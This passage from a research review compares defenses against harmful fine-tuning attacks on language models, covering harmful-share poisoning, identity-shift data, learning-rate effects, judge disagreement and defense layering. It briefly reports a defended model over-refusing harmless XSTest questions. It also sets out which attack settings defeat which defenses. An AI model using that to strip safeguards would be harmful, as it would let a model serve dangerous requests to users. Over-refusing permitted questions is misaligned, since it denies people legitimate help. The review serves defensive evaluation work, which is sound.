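|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.8% (500 examples, 10% harmful) | 4.8% (1,000 examples, 5% harmful) |
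| 150 | 20.1% (1,500 examples, 10% harmful) | 14.2% (1,000 examples, 15% harmful) |
| 200 | 33.6% (2,000 examples, 10% harmful) | 25.5% (1,000 examples, 20% harmful) |

Larger files also mean more training steps, which may explain why the 1,500- and 2,000-example files did more damage than smaller files with the same number of harmful examples. On a file of 10,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, Booster's score reached 73.4%, while the scheduler scored 1.1%. The support firm's file of 1,000 conversations is small by commercial standards, so a hardened model that stays safe with a 10% harmful share in a test this size might not do so with the same share in a customer's real file.

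Booster also did worse when the harmful data came from a source its developer hadn't anticipated. When 10% of the data was harmful, Booster scored 26.8% with examples from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts likely to draw toxic text from a model, and 18.2% with examples from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. The scheduler scored 1.5% and 0.8%.

#### How fair the comparison is

The scheduler trained on 1,000 safe examples during the customer's job, whereas the hardened models went through ordinary fine-tuning with no further help. To test how much the safe examples contribute, Hu and colleagues mixed them in without weighting any of the data. At a harmful share of 30%, this simple mixture scored 11.2%, compared with Booster's 40.6%. Adding the weighting lowered the score to 1.2%. Much of the scheduler's lead over hardening therefore comes from having safe data during fine-tuning,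 which a provider could add without any Bayesian method.

Still, a service that controls training does have this advantage, so the result is relevant to its choice of defense, but less relevant to the choice of a developer who releases open weights.

Two filters did poorly in a smaller test in which 10% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. One used a language model to judge whether each example was harmful to use for fine-tuning. With this filter, the harmful score was 35.2%, no better than the 33.7% with no defense. The other, SAFT, uses unusual patterns in the model's activations to find harmful examples, and the score with it was 27.6%. Hu and colleagues attribute these results to harmful examples that the filters missed. The test didn't include GradShield or LARF, so it doesn't show that all filtering fails.

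The gap between hardening and the scheduler also depended on the model and the task. On Qwen2-7B at a 10% share, Booster scored 1.6% and the scheduler 0.9%, though Booster's task accuracy was about a point higher. On AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions, Booster scored 36.7% and Vaccine 43.4%, compared with 40.7% for the undefended model. As with Alpaca, the varied requests may themselves have weakened refusals, which could explain why hardening that worked on film reviews did so little here.

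### Training-stage defenses and repair under a stronger attack

*Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested data-side defenses, changes to the training algorithm and repair methods on Llama 3 8B. Its own method, Buffer-and-Reinforce, protects a model by temporarily making it unsafe.

Before any customer arrives, the provider trains a small LoRA module, called the buffer, that makes the model comply with harmful requests. During the customer's fine-tuning job, the provider attaches the buffer, keeps it fixed, and trains a separate module on the customer's file. Afterwards the provider removes the buffer.

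This works because of the training loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the next word of an answer. The gradient that raises the model's raw score for that word has size 1 − p. A model that refuses harmful requests might give a harmful word a probability of 0.02, so the gradient is 0.98. With the buffer attached, the probability might be 0.95 and the gradient only 0.05. The customer's module therefore learns little from the harmful examples, but it still learns from the ordinary ones, whose answers the buffer hasn't made more likely.

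The provider then uses a second module, also trained in advance, to strengthen refusals. To protect the customer's task, the provider weakens the parts of this module that overlap with what the customer's module has learned, then averages the two modules. The method acts before, during and after fine-tuning.

Ham and colleagues used 1,000 grade-school math problems mixed with BeaverTails examples, and gave the provider safety data from a different source. This makes the test harder and more realistic than if the defender and attacker used the same source. The table gives harmful scores for each share of harmful examples, averaged over three random seeds, and task accuracy at a 10% share, all in percent. LDIFS, AsFT and Security Vector change the training algorithm. LDIFS penalizes changes in the model's activations, AsFT penalizes weight changes that move away from a safety direction, and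 Security Vector, an earlier method, uses a temporary harmful module.

| Method | Type | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 100% | Task accuracy at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | None | 33.0 | 75.2 | 79.1 | 80.7 | 81.0 | 69.0 |
| SafeInstr | Data-side | 7.9 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 66.3 | 74.0 | 69.4 |
| Lisa | Data-side | 14.7 | 29.9 | 49.9 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 69.5 |
| LDIFS | Algorithm change | 16.6 | 16.4 | 16.5 | 16.9 | 17.6 | 74.1 |
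| AsFT | Algorithm change | 21.1 | 26.7 | 29.6 | 32.2 | 34.1 | 68.4 |
| Security Vector | Algorithm change | 24.3 | 22.1 | 22.8 | 25.3 | 23.9 | 71.3 |
| Safe LoRA | Repair | 20.0 | 26.6 | 31.7 | 41.6 | 53.2 | 73.3 |
| Antidote | Repair | 22.2 | 27.2 | 45.4 | 49.8 | 58.1 | 75.0 |
| Panacea | Repair | 19.9 | 36.2 | 47.4 | 52.5 | 64.2 | 67.1 |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | Several stages | 8.7 | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 76.6 |

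With only 100 safe examples, SafeInstr did as well as Buffer-and-Reinforce on a clean file. As the harmful share rose, those examples counteracted less of the damage, and when all the data was harmful, the model was almost as unsafe as one with no defense. The three repair methods also weakened steadily. Only LDIFS, Security Vector and Buffer-and-Reinforce stayed roughly level.

LDIFS is a surprising runner-up, because it was designed to stop models from forgetting earlier skills, not to counter an attack. But it barely helped on Qwen3-4B, where the harmful score was 71.0% with LDIFS and 72.2% with no defense. Antidote, which had done worse than LDIFS on Llama, lowered the Qwen3 score to 13.0%.

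Some of the other gaps are too small to interpret. At a harmful share of 50%, the standard deviation across the three seeds was 20.1 points for Antidote's score and 22.3 for Panacea's, so a single run of either could have scored well above or below Lisa.

#### How the rivals' settings affected their scores

Ham and colleagues tried several settings for most of the competing methods. Lisa, which penalizes moving away from the safe weights, had a harmful score of 73.6% with a penalty strength of 0.01 and 26.8% with a strength of 10. Its task accuracy was also slightly higher at 10. Hu and colleagues had searched only strengths up to 1 and used 0.01 when they compared Lisa with the scheduler. This choice could partly explain Lisa's weak results in their table, although they tested a different model, for which the best strength may also be different.

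Ham and colleagues' attack was also far stronger than Zhang and colleagues', although the two tests match in the details a reader would normally check. Both groups fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 film-review examples with a harmful share of 10%. Without a defense, the harmful score (the percentage of answers that were harmful) was 5.4% for Zhang and colleagues and 79.4% for Ham and colleagues. With Antidote, the scores were 0.8% and 28.3%.

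#### Computing time

Ham and colleagues timed each stage on the same type of GPU. An ordinary fine-tuning job took 3.9 minutes. Lisa took 11.4 minutes, Panacea 18.2 minutes and AsFT more than three hours. Antidote added 2.1 minutes after an ordinary job, and Safe LoRA added 0.9 minutes. Buffer-and-Reinforce added 15 seconds per job, plus 30 minutes of one-time preparation by the provider.

Lisa's result conflicts with the tests of Booster, in which Lisa added no measurable time. The time Lisa adds evidently depends on how a provider implements it and how many steps it runs on safe data.

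### Whether any study tests all three approaches

None of the three studies puts hardening, data-side defenses and repair into one main comparison.

| Study | Hardening | Data-side defenses | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (SLDR) | None | Lisa, Bayesian Data Scheduler | Antidote, Panacea, one-shot repair, SLDR |
| Hu and colleagues (Bayesian Data Scheduler) | RepNoise, Vaccine, Booster | Lisa, Bayesian Data Scheduler, two filters | None |
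| Ham and colleagues (Buffer-and-Reinforce) | Only in a separate appendix test | SafeInstr, Lisa | Safe LoRA, Antidote, Panacea |

Ham and colleagues come closest to comparing the defenses under the same attack, but they evaluate hardening separately from the other methods. They assume that a fine-tuning service starts with a safety-trained model, and argue that methods that search for a different set of safe weights are hard to apply to it. This objection is reasonable for Vaccine and Booster, which harden a model during its original safety training, but weaker for RepNoise and TAR, which Huang and colleagues list among the defenses tested on already aligned models.

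The scheduler beat Booster and SLDR beat the scheduler, which suggests that SLDR would beat Booster. We can't infer the size of any lead, because gaps between methods don't carry over from one study to another. Lisa's average harmful score was 20.5 points higher than the scheduler's in Hu and colleagues' test, but the two were practically tied in Zhang and colleagues' test. Even the order of SLDR and Booster is uncertain, since the studies used different models and judges.

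A fair test of all three approaches would start every method from the same safety-trained model, give each the same harmful and safe examples, and spend equal effort tuning each one. It would also report separately what each method requires during the customer's fine-tuning job.

### Safety and task accuracy together

A provider can make fine-tuning safer without making the product much worse. In every study, at least one defense greatly reduced the harmful score and either kept task accuracy within a point of undefended fine-tuning or raised it. The hardening methods tested by Hu and colleagues gave too little protection, but they all had higher average accuracy than the undefended model.

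On the math problems, Zhang and colleagues measured 72.1% accuracy with no defense and 76.7% with Lisa, which had lowered accuracy on film reviews by 18 points. Perhaps the original model was already good at math and fine-tuning made it worse, in which case a defense that limits all learning would also limit that damage. Film reviews are a better test of whether a defense preserves what the model learns from the customer's data, because fine-tuning clearly improved the model at that task.

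Even on film reviews, the studies disagree about how much Lisa lowers task performance. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Hu et al. and Ham et al. both found a loss of about one point. Zhang et al. found a loss of 18 points, which probably reflects their settings more than a general flaw in Lisa.

The Bayesian Data Scheduler has the best-supported combination of safety and accuracy. Its creators reported an average harmful score of 1.3% with no loss of accuracy. A competing group, using a similar set-up but a newer model and a different judge, found a harmful score of 1.7% and a 0.6-point loss of accuracy. SLDR and Buffer-and-Reinforce have better or more consistent results in their own papers, but neither appears in the other two studies. The evidence for the scheduler covers LoRA fine-tuning and familiar types of harmful question, and the HarmBench and full-parameter results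 are good reasons not to assume it works as well beyond those conditions.

Harmful score and task accuracy don't measure whether a model has become too cautious. Hu and colleagues tested for this with XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous and harmful questions for comparison. The model trained with the scheduler fully refused 21.2% of the harmless questions, including one about the best way to poison someone in the video game *The Witcher 3*. Hu and colleagues attribute such refusals to the base model's limited understanding of language, but they give no figure for an undefended model.

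## Why do different comparisons name different winners?

One reason is that comparisons use different harmful data. In the GradShield paper, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 dialogue summaries plus 100 harmful examples, testing three kinds of harmful data in turn. LAT-Harmful pairs harmful questions with answers that comply. RTA is a milder set from Anthropic's red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful answers. Identity-shift examples look harmless but teach the model to obey. The table gives attack success rates after fine-tuning.

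| Method | LAT-Harmful | RTA | Identity-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Llama Guard | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| SafeInstr | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| BackdoorAlign | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Safe LoRA | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| GradShield | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Llama Guard and SafeInstr swap ranks between the first column and the last. Llama Guard checks the text of each example, so it can catch the openly harmful LAT-Harmful pairs but misses many identity-shift examples. SafeInstr removes nothing and adds 100 refusals. The LAT-Harmful file also contains 100 answers that comply with the same sort of request, and these evidently outweigh the refusals. Identity-shift examples contain no harmful requests, so the added refusals are the only examples that show the model how to respond to one, which is probably why they work so much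 better there.

The training settings differed too. Hu and colleagues trained for three passes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ on the explicit data, and for five passes at 3 × 10⁻⁴ on the identity-shift data. Longer training at a higher learning rate may explain part of Llama Guard's decline, but it can't explain why SafeInstr improved.

SafeInstr and BackdoorAlign both scored lower than GradShield on RTA, although the GradShield paper says that its method outperforms every competitor. But the gaps are small. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so a rate of 0.06 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.12, not counting variation between training runs.

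The winner also changed with the harmless part of the file. When the same kind of harmful data was mixed into grade-school math problems, OpenAI's Moderation tool did better than BackdoorAlign (0.52 against 0.78). With easy science questions, it did much worse (0.98 against 0.61). A content filter judges each example separately, so the choice of task can't change which harmful examples it removes. Either the task affects how much damage is done by the harmful examples it misses, or the results vary a lot from run to run. Hu and colleagues report no repeated runs for these tests, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

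### The harmful share

GradShield's own result depends on how much of the file is harmful. Hu and colleagues kept the file at 1,000 examples and raised the LAT-Harmful share from 10% to 90%:

| Harmful share | No defense | GradShield, one round | GradShield, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.01 | Not needed |
| 30% | 0.98 | 0.02 | Not needed |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
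| 90% | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

One round of filtering is enough when harmful examples are a minority. GradShield finds its cutoff by looking for two clusters of scores. When most of the file is harmful, the harmful examples may split into a milder and a more severe cluster, in which case the first round would leave the milder ones in. A second round refits the clusters to the remaining examples. When 90% of the examples were harmful, the model still complied with a quarter of harmful requests after two rounds.

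SafeInstr weakened as the harmful share of the data rose in Ham and colleagues' tests, and its rank among defenses can fall too, so the winner can depend on which share a study tests. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared five defenses on Gemma 3 4B and gave the same 100 safe examples to each one that needed them. SafeInstr had the lowest harmful score at a harmful share of 5%, with 3.1%, but came fourth at 10%, with 16.7%, and again at 25%, with 37.5%.

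Yi and colleagues trace this decline to a conflict between two gradients, one from the customer's file and one from the safe examples. On a clean file, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.02, so learning the task hardly affected safety. It fell to −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and to −0.16 when all of it was. SafeGrad, their own method, checks for a conflict at every step. If it finds one, it removes the part of the customer's gradient that opposes the safety gradient:

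g′ = g_user − (g_user · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

With g_user = (3, −1) and g_safe = (0, 2), the dot product is −2 and the squared length of g_safe is 4, so g′ = (3, −1) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (3, 0). The model still learns from the first component, and the second is now zero, so it no longer opposes g_safe. SafeGrad's harmful score stayed between 3.3% and 4.4% at every share from 5% to 25%.

Lisa showed the opposite pattern to SafeInstr when Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on seven tasks using *SafeTuneBed*, their toolkit for running defenses under common conditions. On clean data, Lisa was the worst choice, with attack success rates of up to 0.39, compared with 0.12 to 0.25 for both Vaccine and undefended training. With 30% harmful data mixed into Alpaca, Lisa's rate was 0.186, while the other two both reached 0.385.

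Which of these results matters more depends on what the provider's customers upload. If nearly all the files are clean, a defense that does slightly worse on clean data could leave more unsafe models in total than one that fails against rare, heavily poisoned files.

### Learning rate and number of passes

Customers often need a high learning rate or many passes over the data to make fine-tuning work. Huang and colleagues varied both in their 2024 *Antidote* tests, using a Llama-2-7B model that they had safety-trained themselves. The fine-tuning file held 5,000 examples, 80% of them math problems and 20% harmful. Each table cell gives the harmful score, with math accuracy in parentheses, both in percent.

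| Learning rate | No defense | RepNoise | Vaccine | Lisa | LDIFS | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 52.8 (4.3) | 52.5 (4.8) | 46.5 (1.8) | 52.3 (4.0) | 53.2 (4.0) | 53.5 (4.1) |
| 10⁻⁶ | 70.3 (14.0) | 70.1 (12.6) | 66.0 (10.9) | 55.0 (5.7) | 56.1 (4.8) | 61.8 (11.2) |
| 10⁻⁵ | 80.1 (23.1) | 79.0 (24.9) | 79.4 (25.5) | 64.4 (13.6) | 59.0 (5.4) | 65.6 (17.5) |
| 10⁻⁴ | 77.8 (21.9) | 80.2 (23.5) | 80.6 (24.2) | 73.2 (21.9) | 68.5 (6.1) | 65.3 (16.1) |
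| 10⁻³ | 79.8 (23.3) | 75.5 (24.7) | 77.5 (25.8) | 77.3 (24.7) | 78.5 (14.1) | 68.8 (20.4) |

The method with the lowest harmful score changed with the learning rate. It was Vaccine at 10⁻⁷, Lisa at 10⁻⁶, LDIFS at 10⁻⁵ and Antidote at the two highest rates. The two hardening methods, RepNoise and Vaccine, gave almost no protection at 10⁻⁵ and above. Huang and colleagues explain that larger steps more easily undo the robustness a model acquired before fine-tuning. Lisa and LDIFS are designed to keep the model near its safe starting point, and larger steps carry it further away.

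Some of the low harmful scores are less impressive when accuracy is taken into account. Lisa's 55.0% at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ comes from a model that solved only 5.7% of the problems, so it had hardly learned the task. It is fairer to compare models that reached about the same accuracy. Undefended training reached 14.0% accuracy at 10⁻⁶, with a harmful score of 70.3%. LDIFS needed a learning rate a thousand times higher to reach 14.1%, and its harmful score was then 78.5%, so the provider would have done better with a lower learning rate and no defense than with LDIFS. Lisa does better than both, with a harmful score of 64.4% at 13.6% accuracy.

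Longer training had a similar effect. With five passes through the data, Lisa had a harmful score of 54.8% and an accuracy of 4.5%. With ten, both rose, to 71.5% and 21.7%. Antidote's harmful score was stable, staying between 61.5% and 66.8% from one pass to forty, but a model that gives harmful answers to almost two-thirds of harmful prompts isn't safe enough to release.

Newer hardening methods haven't removed the problem. Zloczower and colleagues attacked six hardened versions of Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate they tested. All six ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

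### Two attacks that look alike

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, roughly 10% of them harmful, and so did Zhang and colleagues, who created SLDR. Without a defense, Hu's group measured an attack success rate of 0.98, while Zhang's group measured a harmful score of 11.4%. Yi and colleagues' test of Llama 3 8B, the previous version of the model, helps explain the difference.

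| | GradShield | SLDR | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Passes through the data | 3 | 20 | 10 |
| LoRA multiplier | 4 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Harmful examples | LAT-Harmful | BeaverTails | Enriched BeaverTails |
| Judge | Refusal phrases | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 3 |
| Undefended Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 11.4% | Not tested |
| Undefended Llama 3 8B | Not tested | 5.4% | 53.1%, averaged over shares of 5 to 25% |

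GradShield's learning rate was ten times SLDR's, but the data and the judge also differed, so the different results can't be attributed to the learning rate alone. The LoRA multiplier differed too. LoRA multiplies the product of its two added matrices by a constant, usually α/r, where r is their inner dimension and α is a setting the researcher chooses. GradShield used 32/8 = 4 and SLDR used 4/32 = 0.125, so the same pair of trained matrices would change the model 32 times as much in GradShield's test.

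SafeGrad and SLDR used the same learning rate, task, file size, batch size and judge, yet their scores for undefended Llama 3 differ about tenfold. The difference in training length would predict the opposite gap, since SLDR made twice as many passes over the data. Likelier causes are the multiplier, which was 16 times larger in SafeGrad's test, and the different harmful examples.

Attack strength affects the ranking because a test can't separate two defenses if both succeed or both fail. Against SLDR's weak attack on Llama 3, five of the seven defenses scored 1% or less. Against GradShield's strong attack, Safe LoRA and SafeInstr both ended close to the undefended model. The two studies with matching learning rates also got opposite results for Lisa. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it lowered the harmful score from 5.4% to 0.9% but reduced task accuracy by 19 points. In Yi and colleagues'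 test, it barely reduced accuracy, but the harmful score was still 50.2%.

### The judge

Automatic judges tend to agree about large differences and disagree about small ones. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight of them with human labels, using two attacks on Llama-2 and Llama-3 that need no fine-tuning. One attack suppresses the activation pattern linked to refusal, and the other, GCG, adds a computed string of characters to the prompt. All eight judges rated the first attack more successful, by 58 to 91 percentage points.

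The automated judges were less reliable about which model GCG broke more often. Human labels put GCG's success rate at 4.2% on Llama-2 and 5.0% on Llama-3, which is not a meaningful difference. The HarmBench classifier put it at 4.4% and 1.9%, and OpenAI's Moderation tool at 3.5% and 7.7%, so the choice between these two tools would decide which model looked safer. The HarmBench classifier missed many answers that contained misinformation, such as fake reviews. The Moderation tool flagged refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons, presumably because the refusals mentioned weapons.

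Reversals can be larger when one judge only looks for stock phrases. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an earlier jailbreak test in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

Phrase matching can still be good enough for a rough ranking. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) ranked 79 models with a keyword judge and with GPT-4o mini, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.87. But in one *FinSafetyBench* (2026) test on financial requests, phrase matching gave an attack success rate of 97%, while three language-model judges gave rates between 67% and 74%. Ranking dozens of models that differ widely is easier than separating a few defenses that score within a few points of each other.

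The attack success rate in GradShield relies on phrase matching, and its list of refusal phrases includes "do not". An answer that explained how to make an explosive and warned the reader "do not drop it" would count as a refusal. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the answers from 1 to 5, where lower is safer, and the better defense still depended on the data. SafeInstr averaged 4.85 on LAT-Harmful, against 1.21 for Llama Guard, but on identity-shift data it averaged 1.24 against 2.98. On RTA, GradShield and Llama Guard score close together, and GradShield is ahead by phrase matching (0.06 to 0.11) but behind by GPT-4.1's ratings (1.20 to 1.12).

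Zhang and colleagues made a similar check with GPT-4o, and SLDR, the Bayesian Data Scheduler and one-shot repair kept the same order as before.

### Who runs the tests

Most comparisons come from researchers proposing their own defense. They know how to set it up and have less reason to spend time tuning someone else's. Hu and colleagues ran Safe LoRA with its default settings, and it did nothing against LAT-Harmful (0.99, compared with 0.98 undefended). Ham and colleagues, who tuned most of the rival methods, found that Safe LoRA lowered the harmful score from 75.2% to 26.6% with a similar share of harmful data. The attacks differed, so tuning may explain only part of that gap, but Safe LoRA's threshold is known to need adjusting from model to model.

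Tuning effort can also vary between rival methods in the same paper. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces the defense PATCHER and compares it with Booster and TAR, among others. For Booster, the researchers tried 16 combinations of two settings and kept the best. For TAR, they used 250 training rounds to match the other methods' training budget and otherwise kept the published recipe. Equal budgets and equal tuning are both reasonable ways to make a comparison fair, but they can favor different methods.

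The choice of attack introduces a subtler bias. A group usually designs a defense to fix a weakness it has found in earlier ones, then tests all of them under conditions that expose it. Huang and colleagues noticed that defenses failed at high learning rates, and by default they tested at a rate where Antidote did best. Yi and colleagues noticed that mixing in safe data fails as the harmful share of the data rises, and they made that share their main test. Such experiments are legitimate and reveal real failures, but they also make it likely that each new paper will report a new winner.

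Readers can rarely correct for this by comparing the papers, because their tests overlap so little. Hossain and colleagues examined 24 recent defenses and found that over 60% were tested on a combination of datasets that no other method used.

### What a fair protocol would fix

A fair comparison would give every method the same model and data, and test it against openly harmful examples, identity-shift examples and clean files, because a defense that handles one may fail on another. Each attack would need to be run with several shares of harmful data and at least two learning rates. Testers should pick those rates by checking how well an undefended model learns the customer's task, since customers will do the same. They should also report every LoRA setting and the undefended model's harmful score, which is a better measure of an attack's strength than the learning rate.

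Every defense, including any that the testers invented, should get the same number of tuning attempts. The testers should choose its settings on one set of attacks and report results on another, so that no defense is tuned to the final test. *TamperBench* (2026) includes a tool for tuning defenses in a similar way. Hossain and colleagues' toolkit uses the same data and judges for all methods, but they mostly copied the settings for their own tests from earlier papers, so the tuning problem remains. Results should also include the computing resources each defense uses. SafeGrad's main version used almost four times as much GPU memory and time as undefended training, and one and a half times as much as Lisa.

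Each test also needs several random seeds. Hu and colleagues used five on identity-shift data, where BackdoorAlign's attack success rate averaged 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so a single run could have made it look excellent or poor. Small sets of test prompts add to the noise. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* reports two runs of the same setup on ten prompts, with refusal rates of 20% and 40%, a difference of only two answers.

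The same judge should score every method, and testers should check its scores against a second judge of a different kind and a sample of human labels. If testers also publish the models' answers, other researchers can rescore them when a better judge is available.

All of this is feasible. Testing eight defenses on three kinds of data, with four proportions of harmful examples, three learning rates and three seeds, would take 864 fine-tuning runs. At the 3.9 minutes that Ham and colleagues measured for an ordinary job, those runs would take about 56 hours on one GPU. Slower defenses, tuning and judging would multiply that time, but Hossain and colleagues spent about 200 GPU-hours on a study with far fewer methods.

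## Do defenses at several stages add up?

A provider could harden its model, filter the customer's file and repair the fine-tuned model, all for the same job. Every layer takes computing time, and some layers lower task accuracy, so the provider needs to know how much protection a second or third layer adds.

Let H₀ be the harmful score after fine-tuning with no defense, H_A the score with defense A alone, H_B the score with defense B alone, and H_AB the score with both. The two defenses are additive if their reductions sum:

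H_AB = H₀ − (H₀ − H_A) − (H₀ − H_B) = H_A + H_B − H₀

They are independent if each lets through the same fraction of the harm whether or not the other is in use, so that the remaining risks multiply:

H_AB = H₀ × (H_A/H₀) × (H_B/H₀) = H_A × H_B / H₀

They are interfering if the pair does worse than the better one alone:

H_AB > min(H_A, H_B)

Suppose the undefended score is 60%, defense A lowers it to 40% and defense B lowers it to 30%. Together they would score 10% if their effects were additive and 20% if they were independent. A score above 30% would mean that the defenses interfere with each other. A score between 20% and 30% would mean that A still helps, but that B alone would stop much of what A stops.

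Additivity is a demanding standard because it requires that defenses A and B never prevent the same harmful answer. It is also impossible when both defenses are strong. For example, if each alone lowers the score from 60% to 20%, subtracting both reductions from 60% gives −20%.

### Safety data before and during fine-tuning

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, ran the four tests that these formulas require. They used 52,000 conversations to teach the Llama-2-7B base model, which has no safety training, to follow instructions. They trained a second version on the same conversations plus about 7,700 harmful prompts paired with answers from Llama-2-7b-Chat, most of them presumably refusals. They then fine-tuned both versions on four datasets, either unchanged or with safe examples mixed in. The safe examples followed SafeInstr, which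 adds plain refusals, or BackdoorAlign, which puts a secret prefix in front of them.

This experiment uses ordinary safety training, with no simulated attack or perturbation. The results therefore show how safety data before fine-tuning combines with safety data during it, and are only indirect evidence about hardening.

Two of the datasets, Alpaca and a set of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries, are harmless. The third has 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. The fourth has 100 harmless list-format examples from Alpaca, such as three tips for staying healthy, which do a lot of damage for so few examples. The table gives harmful scores in percent, with the two predictions from the formulas above.

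| Fine-tuning data | Safe examples | Neither | Safety training only | Safe examples only | Both | Additive prediction | Independent prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | BackdoorAlign | 55.3 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Alpaca | SafeInstr | 55.3 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 21.7 | 8.7 | 18.5 |
| Summaries | BackdoorAlign | 55.7 | 29.7 | 26.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 14.0 |
| Summaries | SafeInstr | 55.7 | 29.7 | 17.7 | 2.7 | Below 0 | 9.4 |
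| Harmful pairs | BackdoorAlign | 75.3 | 64.0 | 24.7 | 27.3 | 13.3 | 21.0 |
| Harmful pairs | SafeInstr | 75.3 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 44.3 | 37.7 | 41.6 |
| Lists | BackdoorAlign | 79.0 | 69.7 | 14.0 | 53.7 | 4.7 | 12.3 |
| Lists | SafeInstr | 79.0 | 69.7 | 54.7 | 60.7 | 45.3 | 48.2 |

Hsiung and colleagues don't state how many test prompts they used, but their scores move in steps of a third of a point, which implies about 300. With that many prompts, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. The additive prediction combines three scores, so its margin is about 9 points. Differences between training runs would add to both margins.

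On Alpaca, safety training lowered the harmful score by 23.0 points and BackdoorAlign lowered it by 29.3. If those reductions added up, the two together would score 3.0%. They scored 3.7%, far below the 15.2% expected if the defenses acted independently. Results on the summaries were much the same. But on Alpaca, with the same safety training and customer data, combining safety training with SafeInstr gave a score of 21.7%, 13 points worse than the additive prediction and close to the independent one.

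On the list data, BackdoorAlign worked much worse when safety training came first. The harmful score was 14.0% with BackdoorAlign alone and 53.7% with both, a gap far too large to come from the choice of prompts. SafeInstr also did 6 points worse with safety training on this data, but a difference of that size could be chance.

Hsiung and colleagues conclude that combining defenses before and during fine-tuning strengthens a model more than using either alone. This holds for their two harmless tasks but not for the lists, and they don't explain why. The reason may be that a model that already refuses harmful requests has little to learn from the added refusals. Its training loss on them would be low, so it would never form a strong link between the secret prefix and refusing. This would matter most on the small datasets, where BackdoorAlign added only about ten safe examples, compared with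 about 500 for Alpaca. But it also added about ten to the harmful pairs, and there combining the defenses made the result only 2.7 points worse, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The 14.0% may be the odd result, because it comes from a single model without safety training. Hsiung and colleagues also trained six models on smaller sets of safety data, and with BackdoorAlign all seven safety-trained models scored between 53.7% and 64.0% on the lists. But every comparison uses that same model without safety training, which may have scored low by chance or because it refused almost everything. The study reports no measure of usefulness for this task, so an overcautious model would look like a safe one.

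#### What the paper means by "additive"

Hsiung and colleagues' main claim is that refusals generally last longer when the safety data is unlike the customer's data. For each safety example, they averaged the similarity between its internal representation and those of the customer's examples. They then trained models on the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar examples, the least similar ones, or a random selection. Harmful scores were up to 10.33 points lower with low-similarity data than with high-similarity data. The researchers suggest that a model whose safety training resembles the customer's task overfits during fine-tuning and loses its refusals.

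They call this benefit additive because low-similarity data still helped when they used SafeInstr or BackdoorAlign during fine-tuning. The formula implies something stronger, that the harmful score would fall by the same amount with or without those defenses. But with 5,000 safety examples and Alpaca, switching from high to low similarity lowered the score by 5.0 points with no other defense, 10.3 with SafeInstr and 9.0 with BackdoorAlign.

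Most of these gaps are within the margin of error, but their direction is more convincing because low-similarity data gave the lower score in all 16 comparisons that included SafeInstr or BackdoorAlign. A provider could therefore keep several safety-trained versions of a model and give each customer the one whose safety data least resembles the uploaded file. Hsiung and colleagues also advise keeping safety data private, because an attacker who has it could choose fine-tuning examples that resemble it.

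### Adding Lisa to a filter or a hardened model

The papers that introduced Lisa and Booster contain closer tests of layering. Lisa alternates between training on safe examples and on the user's data, and penalizes large weight changes in either phase. Huang and colleagues combined Lisa with Vaccine, which hardens a model against shifts in its activations, and with a content filter. In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues combined Lisa with Booster, which hardens a model by simulating one harmful training step. The scores in the table are percentages, averaged over several shares of harmful data.

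| Pair | Task | Neither | First only | Lisa only | Both | Additive prediction | Independent prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine and Lisa | Film reviews | 48.3 | 46.9 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 38.2 | 38.4 |
| Content filter and Lisa | Film reviews | 45.9 | 39.1 | 39.9 | 34.2 | 33.1 | 34.0 |
| Booster and Lisa | Math problems | 27.6 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 1.9 | Below 0 | 4.3 |

Vaccine and Lisa together did better than the sum of their separate effects would predict. Vaccine alone lowered the average score by only 1.4 points, but adding it to Lisa lowered the score by a further 6.7 points.

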